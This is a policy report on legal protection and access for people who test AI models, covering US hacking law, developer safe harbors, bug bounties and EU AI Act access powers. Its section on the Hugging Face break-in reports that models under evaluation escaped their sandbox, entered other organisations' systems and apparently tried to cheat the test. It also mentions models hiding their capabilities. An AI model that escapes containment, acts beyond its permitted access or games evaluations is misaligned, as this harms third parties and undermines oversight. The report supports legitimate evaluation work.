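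In Britain, a person who possesses an indecent image of a child can argue that she had a legitimate reason, but that defence doesn't apply to making one, which courts take to include creating it on a computer. A child-safety charity may therefore be able to justify examining an image that somebody else produced, but not testing whether a model will produce another.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate abuse imagery. Testers would need this authorisation beforehand, so the scheme would not protect an independent researcher who acts alone. That limit is sensible for this kind of material, because a general research exception would give people who collect abuse imagery an excuse that the police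 would find hard to disprove.

The closest American proposal is narrower. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill in 2025 to encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse imagery. Clean training data makes a model less likely to produce such images, but someone still has to check the finished model, and the bill would do little to change an outside tester's legal position. The supportive preamble to the EU's 2026 amendments also does not create an exception to national criminal law.

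### Tests that reach other people's systems

A developer can permit attacks on its own model but not on anyone else's computers, and a test of a capable AI agent may end up attacking those.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment with one restricted link to the outside. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that the models found a flaw in that link on 9 July, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's systems two days later. They carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that the models were trying to cheat on the test.

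Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar evaluations. Two of them had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected.

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a prosecutor or victim could plausibly accuse a company of recklessness in such a case. They point to a CFAA provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and did far more harm than he intended.

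The argument's weak point is intent. Under that provision, recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access itself must be intentional. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic apparently meant their models to stay inside the test environment. No court has decided whether a model's apparent purpose counts as its developer's intention. A victim might do better with an ordinary negligence claim, which doesn't require intent. The case for intent would be much stronger if a company ran the same kind of test again without fixing a weakness it already knew about.

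Outside evaluators face the same problem and have fewer lawyers. An evaluator who runs an agent with internet access under a contract with OpenAI has only OpenAI's permission. The Justice Department's policy may not help either, because it covers only research designed to avoid harm. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks, the containment measures and the names of those who approved each test. Their firm sells advice on this, but such records would clearly help a careful tester answer an accusation of recklessness.

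### How far the law deters researchers

In a survey published in 2016 by a working group convened by the US Commerce Department, 60% of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Albert and colleagues cite a 2017 study, based on a survey of researchers and requests to companies for permission to test their products, that also found evidence of deterrence. Both studies predate *Van Buren*, the Justice Department's policy and ChatGPT, and people who have had legal trouble may be more likely to answer such surveys.

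More recent evidence concerns AI directly but measures opinion. In March 2024, 23 experts called for legal protection for people who test AI models in good faith, and more than 350 others signed a letter in support. The signatures show that worry about legal risk is common among specialists, but not how many tests people abandoned because of it.

Legal threats against security researchers are better documented. Attrition.org and its successor, run by Disclose.io, have collected examples going back decades. The collection proves that companies make such threats, but it can't show how often, because many recipients presumably give in quietly. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court in 2024 that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. OpenAI said this in its defense and did not bring a CFAA claim, but a researcher who uses similar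 prompts could reasonably see it as a warning.

Actual lawsuits over testing AI models are much harder to find. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no court had ruled on how the CFAA applies to frontier models. Research has also flourished despite the uncertainty. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted more than 2,000 papers on attacks against machine-learning systems between 2014 and 2020, when the law was less favourable than it is now. However, many researchers in this field work on models that they run on their own computers, which requires nobody's permission. The law may therefore push research towards openly available models and away from the commercial ones that most people use.

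The evidence suggests that legal risk discourages some tests, but does not show that it prevents most of them. Account bans have a more direct effect than the CFAA, at least for researchers backed by a university's lawyers. For a student or an independent researcher, a lawsuit can do harm long before a judge decides who is right. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority sued three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who planned to give a talk at the DEF CON conference about flaws in its fare cards. A judge blocked the talk the day before it was scheduled. Ten days later, after the conference had ended, another judge lifted the order and suggested that the authority had read the CFAA too broadly.

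## Proposals to protect good-faith testers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should offer protection from lawsuits and bans to anyone who tests a released model in good faith. Researchers shouldn't have to wait for an invitation, they argue, because developers choose whom to invite. They write that applicants to developers' research programmes may never get an answer, and that there is a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helps. Researchers who worry about a ban may also study milder problems, for example by testing text when images would reveal more.

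This description draws on informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues. They admit that it leaves out anyone the risk had already deterred. They also know of user accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended during public-interest research, but they withhold most details to protect the researchers.

According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), the March 2024 open letter supporting the proposal pointed out that people who look for security flaws in ordinary software can rely on company promises, established disclosure practices and the Justice Department's charging policy. People who test AI models for other dangers had no comparable protection.

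### The legal and technical safe harbors

Under the proposal, each developer would make two public commitments. One, the legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, a researcher who follows the developer's disclosure rules. The developer would treat her research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive its terms of service as far as the research requires. If someone else sued her, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

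The technical safe harbor would protect a researcher's account. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research and would not limit research because the results might hurt the company. It would also offer an appeal and restore any account it had closed wrongly.

In return, researchers accept duties borrowed from computer security. They test only the systems the developer has listed, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the developer time to fix the flaws. If they come across other people's data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

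Longpre and colleagues say that a company's promise protects researchers from civil claims but not from prosecution. It does offer some protection from prosecution, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove unauthorized access if the computer's owner had given written permission. The promise would not help with laws on child sexual abuse imagery, under which the developer's consent is irrelevant.

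### Who decides what good faith is

In 2024 Anthropic and Meta each reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential to remove this power, because a company could use it to withdraw protection from researchers whose findings it dislikes.

For lawsuits, a court could judge the researcher's conduct afterwards. Account bans need a faster decision, and the proposal describes two ways to get one:

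- **Review before testing.** A university or another trusted body approves researchers and gives them access keys. The developer can trace each key, and the body that issued it is responsible for misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan as a similar intermediary for research on its social media data.
- **Review after a ban.** The developer can suspend an account, but the researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who decides within perhaps 30 days.

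A more detailed proposal combines the two approaches. A researcher registers her institution, subject and timetable in advance. If the developer's systems flag her account, the developer's staff check that her institution is recognised, her prompts fit her plan and she has followed the disclosure rules. If she never registered, the developer can suspend her account.

That sketch would not have protected Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned and whose ban the proposal describes in most detail. He is one of the paper's 23 authors, and it lists no institution for him. An appeal open to everyone would suit independent testers better, but they would lose access while waiting for the result.

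### What developers promise

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere offered some legal protection, mostly for security research, while Google, Inflection and Midjourney offered none. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to let users appeal a ban. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, which suggests that developers will sometimes change a policy when researchers ask.

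Since then, developers have expanded their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems such as planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns to which researchers must apply. As of June 2026, Anthropic's bug bounty also excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether researchers acted in good faith, but said it would generally presume good faith if they followed its policy.

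According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Google's programme accepts three of four categories of prompt attack and redirects reports about harmful content. As of February 2026, xAI told bounty hunters that they took part at their own risk, and capped the damages they could recover from the company at $200.

| Developer | Reports of jailbreaks | Promise not to sue |
|---|---|---|
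| OpenAI | Outside its public bounty; private campaigns by application (2026) | Covered research on model issues that followed its policy (2024) |
| Anthropic | Outside its bug bounty; separate email address (2026) | Covered security research only (2024) |
| Google | Harmful content goes to a separate channel (2026) | None found (2024) |
| Meta | Excluded flaws that it could not reproduce consistently (2025) | Covered some security and privacy flaws, at Meta's sole discretion (2024) |
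| xAI | Separate email address (2026) | None in its published security notice (2026) |

A developer can rewrite these policies at any time, so the dates matter. OpenAI's general disclosure page contains no promise not to sue and refers researchers to its bug bounty rules.

A safe harbor may protect research on a flaw even if the developer pays no reward for finding it. As of July 2024, OpenAI paid for research on model issues only in very limited cases, but promised legal protection for all such research that followed its policy. Other developers are less clear about whether they protect research they don't reward, and a cautious researcher may read "out of scope" as a warning of legal risk.

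The same problem exists across the industry. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67% had a safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of the others. But only three of the eleven policies that took a position on jailbreaking accepted reports of it. Google rejected them on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. These are sensible reasons not to pay a reward, but they don't justify suing or banning the person who made the report.

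### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026, a standard promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It covers attempts to find flaws and "unintended outcomes", which includes testing for biased or dangerous answers that a security policy might leave out. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts the promise agrees not to sue good-faith researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical safeguards. The company also gives them a limited exemption from its terms of service and, if somebody else takes legal action against them, will confirm on request that they acted in good faith.

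The statement covers only research reported to the company while its programme is active, and only systems that the company owns or controls. A shop that adopts the statement can authorize tests of its own chatbot, but not of the OpenAI model the chatbot may run on.

The statement is close to the legal safe harbor of 2024 but has no real equivalent of the technical one. The exemption from the terms of service would help a researcher argue against a ban, but the statement gives her no right to appeal or to get her account back. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for customers and researchers, advises that the company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, the guide says they should look to best practices and standards, but HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute if they disagree about those too.

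It is unclear who has adopted the statement. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers, but neither the announcement nor Johnson's article about the launch names any adopters. Customers must turn on the AI statement themselves, whereas new programmes get HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research by default. Even the older one covered only 171 of 590 programmes by May 2026, about four years after its launch, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). Pwnkit, which makes an automated hacking tool, counted only programmes visible to an ordinary researcher's account and did not count adopters of the AI statement.

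### When one flaw affects many developers

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need to know whom to tell about the flaws they find. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that AI researchers lack the standard rules that security testers have for reporting flaws. A flaw in a model may affect its developer and every company that has built a product on it. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may also work on competitors' models.

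*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Longpre wrote with several of the same colleagues and others, proposes a system modelled on software security:

- Researchers would describe flaws in a standard report that includes the system, its version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the possible harm.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaws and protect the people who report them.
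- A coordination centre would pass each report to all the developers and other companies that the flaw might affect.

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this system. Before designing it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues examined 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three let people report anonymously, and the researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

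Researchers who report a flaw through FLARE-AI answer questions about whether it has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the researcher gets guidance on which authorities to contact and can't submit the report through the system, because sending that evidence could be a crime. Other reports can go to many developers, agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

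Wider reporting can also increase a researcher's legal risk. If she tests five developers' models and sends all five the same report, she may be admitting to each that she broke its terms, and one developer's safe harbor does not bind the other four. Coordination therefore works best if most developers adopt similar safe harbors, or if a statute protects researchers from all of them.

### A promise, a charging policy and a statute

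Legal protection for researchers could take three forms. A company can promise not to act against them, an enforcement agency can announce that it won't bring cases against them, as the Justice Department did in 2022, or a legislature can grant them immunity.

| | Company's promise | Agency's policy | Statutory immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit by the developer | Ruled out if the researcher keeps to the terms | Still possible | Ruled out if the statute covers civil claims |
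| Prosecution for hacking | Harder, because the owner authorized the access | Unlikely, but only by that agency | Ruled out if the statute covers crimes |
| Closed account | Restored, if the promise covers accounts | Stays closed | Stays closed, unless the statute says otherwise |
| Who can withdraw it | The developer | The agency | The legislature |

Since 2023, Belgian law has given immunity to people who look for security flaws without permission, provided they mean no harm, do no more than necessary and report promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity authority. They also need the authority's consent to publish.

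*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case to US policymakers for protecting good-faith testers, but the state bills that Disclose.io examined don't provide that protection. Harley Geiger, who coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, told the Stanford workshop that real examples of research abandoned for legal reasons would help get such laws passed. Those examples are hard to collect, because people who drop a project for fear of a lawsuit have little reason to publicise it.

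In 2023, a team that included Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, and it began to print pieces of its training data, some containing personal details. Suppose a researcher finds a similar leak, getting a chatbot to print what look like strangers' phone numbers. She reports it, the developer closes her account, and after 90 days she publishes her method without the numbers.

If the developer has made both promises in the 2024 proposal, it can't sue a researcher who gets its model to reveal phone numbers, and she can appeal to get her account back. But she may have trouble showing that she kept to the rules. One phone number proves little, because the model may have made it up. She needs several to show that it memorised real data, but she also has a duty to stop when personal data appears, so collecting a second number could be a breach. A good promise would let researchers collect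 the minimum needed to prove a leak. Even then, it would not bind the people whose numbers she saw, and they might have claims under data protection law.

The Justice Department's policy probably protects her from federal prosecution, since a leak of private data is a security flaw. But prosecution was always less likely than action by the developer, which can still sue her and keep her account closed.

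A statute protecting good-faith testers could end a lawsuit against a researcher at an early stage, whether or not the developer had promised anything. It would restore her account only if it also limited developers' power to close accounts, and legislators might find that limit harder to justify than immunity from lawsuits. If the statute followed the Belgian model, she would need an official's consent before publishing.

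The developer's promise helps a tester most when she loses her account. If she publishes, she benefits more from the statute, because an embarrassed developer then has the strongest reason to argue that its promise never applied. HackerOne's guide says that a company can't remove protection retroactively, but she might have to go to court to enforce that.

### Malicious users and dangerous findings

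Developers may worry that malicious users will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues respond convincingly that, in a lawsuit, a court would examine what the person did, and someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would not qualify as a good-faith tester. The worry is more serious for account bans, because a developer may have to decide within minutes whether to stop a user who is asking about nerve agents. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that a request to find weaknesses in code can come from a defender or an attacker. Registering researchers in advance would help with the most dangerous subjects. Tests for bias or copying carry much less risk, so developers could leave those testers' accounts open while they investigate.

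Another objection is that a safe harbor could encourage people to publish dangerous methods. Developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published, but flaws in AI models often can't be fixed in that time, since even Google says that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. A researcher can usually warn the public without publishing the exact prompts, but she may have to share them with experts who want to check her result. A fixed deadline is a poor rule for methods that could help someone build a biological weapon. An independent body, rather than the developer, could decide when to release the details, because a developer might want to keep an embarrassing flaw secret indefinitely.

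### What protection leaves out

A safe harbor for released models does not help with testing before release, when a developer could still decide not to launch. It also leaves researchers with black-box access. Longpre and colleagues concede that rigorous work often requires access to a model's internals and a version that doesn't change during the study. With only black-box access, a tester may be unable to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Longpre and colleagues present the safe harbor as a precondition for broader access, which developers would have to grant separately.

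Even a perfect safe harbor would not pay for tests or require a developer to act on the results. Piao and colleagues describe a team that told several companies that their language systems were vulnerable to invisible changes in the text. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

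## Access through public authorities in the European Union

Even with a safe harbor, the developer decides who sees an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. On another view, the state should decide. The law could empower a public authority to test models itself and send in experts, or it could give researchers a right to access and let the authority decide who qualifies. The European Union has tried the first approach for AI models and the second for data held by large online platforms.

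The main advantage of giving a public authority the power to examine models is that developers can't choose or refuse their examiner. In May 2026, before its powers applied, the EU could see only what developers chose to show it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

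A regulator's power to punish developers may make them less open. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had so far favoured evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power.

### The AI Office's powers, step by step

Article 55 of the AI Act leaves the testing of models with systemic risk to their providers. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this class. The AI Office can then check a provider's work in four steps:

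1. It talks to the provider informally. The European Commission regards these compliance dialogues as its first choice.
2. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. The demand must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines.
3. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself.
4. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

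According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model only on one of two grounds, and must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office got under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel.

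Suppose a developer reports that its model can't help anyone attack a power grid, but the test records it gives the Office contain only a multiple-choice quiz. The Office could then test the model itself, because the records don't show whether the developer met its duty. If the scientific panel had warned that the model posed this risk, the Office could have started an evaluation without showing that the developer's documents were inadequate.

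A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a demand for information or gives a misleading answer. Article 92 doesn't let officials enter a developer's premises and take the model, so the Office depends on the threat of fines and losing the European market.

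A provider can sometimes avoid an order under Article 93 by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to a similar procedure in EU competition law. For example, a provider could offer to give an outside evaluator regular access. If the Commission made that commitment binding, a voluntary arrangement would become a legal duty that the provider could not end at will.

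### Weights, source code and outside experts

Under Article 92, the Commission may request access through an API (an interface through which software can query a model) or other appropriate technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the details. Access can include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change its state while it runs. It can extend to all the access that the provider's own employees have.

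The Commission can set technical requirements such as speed, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test questions. It can also order the provider to stop logging what the testers do. Otherwise, the provider could read the test prompts and might train the model to pass that particular test.

As written, these powers go further than OpenAI's agreements with its four outside evaluators, under which the company decides what to show them. But Article 92 covers access to a model and does not mention private interviews with staff, which METR considers important.

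The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out any of these evaluations on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. The provider may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months, but the regulation does not say that such contracts disqualify an expert. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all have current agreements with OpenAI. The Commission would lose some of the most experienced evaluators if it excluded everyone with a recent contract, but accepting them might mean that a developer is examined by someone who hopes to work for it again.

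The experts must keep what they learn confidential, and neither Article 92 nor the regulation gives them a right to publish. METR can publish conclusions about Anthropic without the company's approval, so an expert with deeper access under the Act might be able to tell the public less than METR can. The experts investigate the Commission's questions, and a university researcher can't use Article 92 to pursue her own.

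The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, supported the draft access rules as a clarification of the Act. A developer might argue that they add new powers to the Act, which an implementing regulation cannot do. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 seems wide enough to cover access to a model's weights. A rule on urgent cases may be easier to challenge because it allows the Commission to keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of infringement, although the regulation is based on two provisions about evaluations and the procedure for fines.

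### The first requests for information

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay did not affect Articles 91 and 92, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

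The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, including what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations.

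After the companies answered the safety questions, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in early November how often their models had escaped from test environments, which models had done so and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Requests for information under Article 91 are of limited use when the companies don't have the information.

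Some legal experts argue that the Act doesn't cover a model that is still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* partly agreed, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Office could demand access to a model in testing only after it had caused harm. Yet in July the Commission had said that the Office would work with specialised evaluators to assess the most advanced models before they reached the EU market. If the official is right, the Office would need the developers' agreement to do so.

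As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still building secure environments where it could test models itself. Nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights.

### Who must use outside evaluators

Press accounts often describe outside testing in Europe as a recommendation. Virkkunen, by contrast, told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. Neither description fits every developer, because three rules apply to different groups:

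| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Every provider of a model with systemic risk | Testing, which the provider's own staff may do |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Providers that signed the safety chapter | Testing by independent outsiders, with two exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Every provider of a general-purpose model | Access for the Commission or its experts on request |

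The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta declined. A provider that hasn't signed must convince the Commission in some other way that it meets its duties, and could try to do so with internal tests alone. A signatory that breaks the Code loses its easiest proof of compliance with Article 55, but doesn't automatically break the law. The Commission also considers a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

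The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two situations in which a signatory can skip outside evaluation. In the first, the signatory has shown that its model is as safe as another model that has already met the Code's requirements, as a developer might do for a minor update to a chatbot. In the second, it can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

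The think tank interface had argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search, and the Code comes close to this. The think tank also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. The Code instead describes the qualifications an evaluator needs and lets the developer choose the evaluator, so a developer could pick a lenient one.

After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators who test responsibly, and they normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This protection is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but it covers only evaluators the developer has accepted.

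### "Appropriate" access at three levels

The Code also requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations but is less exact about the rest. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make the term more concrete. Suppose a biologist wants to find out whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus:

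| Level | What she can do | What the developer tells her | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black-box) | Question versions without safety training or filters, and read the model's reasoning | Topics excluded from the training data, the main safeguards, and brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 2 (grey-box) | Also train the model on virology data and see the probability of each word in its answers | Also how it carried out its own tests | At least 20 business days |
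| 3 (white-box) | Also read and change the model's internal calculations, and test its safety filters separately | Also its full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

If the model gets a step in the recipe wrong, a biologist with the first level of access may not be able to tell whether it was nearly right. With the second level, she might see that the model ranked the correct answer just below the one it gave, and that a little extra training makes it give the correct one. With the third, she could look inside the model for signs that it was hiding what it could do.

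Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They treat the first level as the minimum signatories must provide, and suggest it for minor updates or models with low systemic risk. The Code's introduction, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is stricter. It says signatories will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If access follows the same rule, the biologist should usually get the second level for a powerful new model.

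Practice may also change what the Code requires. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Goodfire study the inner workings of its models during training. If such agreements become common, a regulator could reasonably argue that this kind of access is the state of the art.

Evaluators have also had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Giving evaluators 20 business days may delay a launch, and if the developer keeps changing the model during that time, the evaluators may test a different version from the one the public gets.

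### How vetted researchers get platform data

Under the AI Act and the Code, either the Commission or the developer chooses the tester. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets researchers themselves apply for access to data. Its Article 40 covers the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The procedure for non-public data has four steps:

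1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in her own country or in the platform's. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data and promise to publish her results free of charge. Her project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them.
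2. The coordinator in the platform's country, often Ireland, decides whether to approve her and send the platform a request. It generally has 80 working days to do so.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative.
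4. The coordinator decides on any changes, and the platform provides the data, for example in a secure online environment.

A psychologist could use this route to find out how often a video app recommends posts about self-harm to teenagers. Only the company has the full record of what it recommended to whom.

This route opened only on 29 October 2025, three years after the Act became law, because the Commission first had to adopt detailed rules. Most of the early record therefore concerns a simpler part of Article 40, which lets researchers ask platforms directly for public data. In January 2024 the Commission asked 17 companies what they had done to give researchers access to data, according to the Cyprus Mail's *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024). In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data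 too hard to get. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research.

The fine may make other platforms more cooperative, but it came too late for researchers who wanted X's data to study the June 2024 European elections. If platforms resisted sharing public posts, AI developers would probably be even more reluctant to give access to unreleased models.

### A similar right over AI models

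Harrington and Vermeulen argue for better access to AI models in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), a report that Mozilla commissioned from the data rights agency AWO. According to The Living Library's summary, *External Researcher Access to Closed Foundation Models*, they object that developers decide who may study their models and often favour researchers whose work fits the company's priorities. High costs keep other researchers out.

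A right modelled on Article 40 would directly address the first complaint. A regulator, not the developer, would decide whether a researcher was qualified and independent. The developer could still object that a request exposed a trade secret, but it would have to propose an alternative, and the regulator would make the final decision. The researcher would also have to publish her results, whereas the Commission's experts under the AI Act must keep what they learn confidential.

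Much of what researchers want to know about AI is in ordinary records, such as a developer's incident reports, the transcripts of its safety tests and its statistics on how people use a chatbot. The procedure would need few changes to cover these records. A psychologist could ask how often teenagers discuss self-harm with a chatbot in much the same way as she could ask about the video app. Article 40 may already cover some of this material, because it applies to AI tools that form part of a very large platform, such as Grok on X.

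The model itself is harder to fit into the procedure, for several reasons:

- Someone has to run it. A platform can hand over a file that the researcher opens on her own computer, but a frontier model needs expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* points out that even a person who has a model's weights needs the computing infrastructure to use them. A right to access would therefore be worth little to a small university unless the law also said who pays.
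- The researcher can't describe everything she needs in advance. An application for data can list the posts and dates. In red-teaming, each answer suggests the next question, so a regulator would have to approve a method and a budget of time and computing power.
- Developers change and retire models. Last year's recommendations stay the same in a platform's records, whereas a researcher can repeat a test only if the developer keeps the old version running.
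- Access can itself be dangerous. Leaked platform data mainly threatens people's privacy, but a model without safeguards could help a thief plan a cyberattack.

*Structured Access for Third Party Research* considers a way around some of these problems, in which researchers study a closed model through a special interface. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and could give each researcher only the functions her project needs. A study of political bias might need only a fixed version of the released model and enough free queries. A regulator could approve that access without much risk, but a study of weapons would need far stricter checks.

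### Secrets, security and staff

Developers can object that officials or experts may leak their trade secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect confidential information, including source code, and the implementing regulation requires the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing her. But Article 92 does not let a developer refuse access because the material is secret, whereas Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets a platform ask for changes to a data request on that ground. The AI Act thus protects secrets after the Commission has seen them. This is sensible for a regulator with a duty of secrecy, but a right of access for hundreds of university researchers would need something closer to Article 40.

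The security objection is stronger, because stolen weights can't be recalled. When Politico asked in May how the Commission would protect a model it had access to, a spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work through an interface or at the developer's offices, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. The implementing regulation allows this, but the Commission would then have to trust the developer to switch off its logs, or verify that it had.

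National security law may also hinder access. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two models to comply with an American national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). If the Commission demanded access to a model covered by such an order, the developer might have to choose between a European fine and American penalties, and the AI Act has no clear provision for resolving that conflict.

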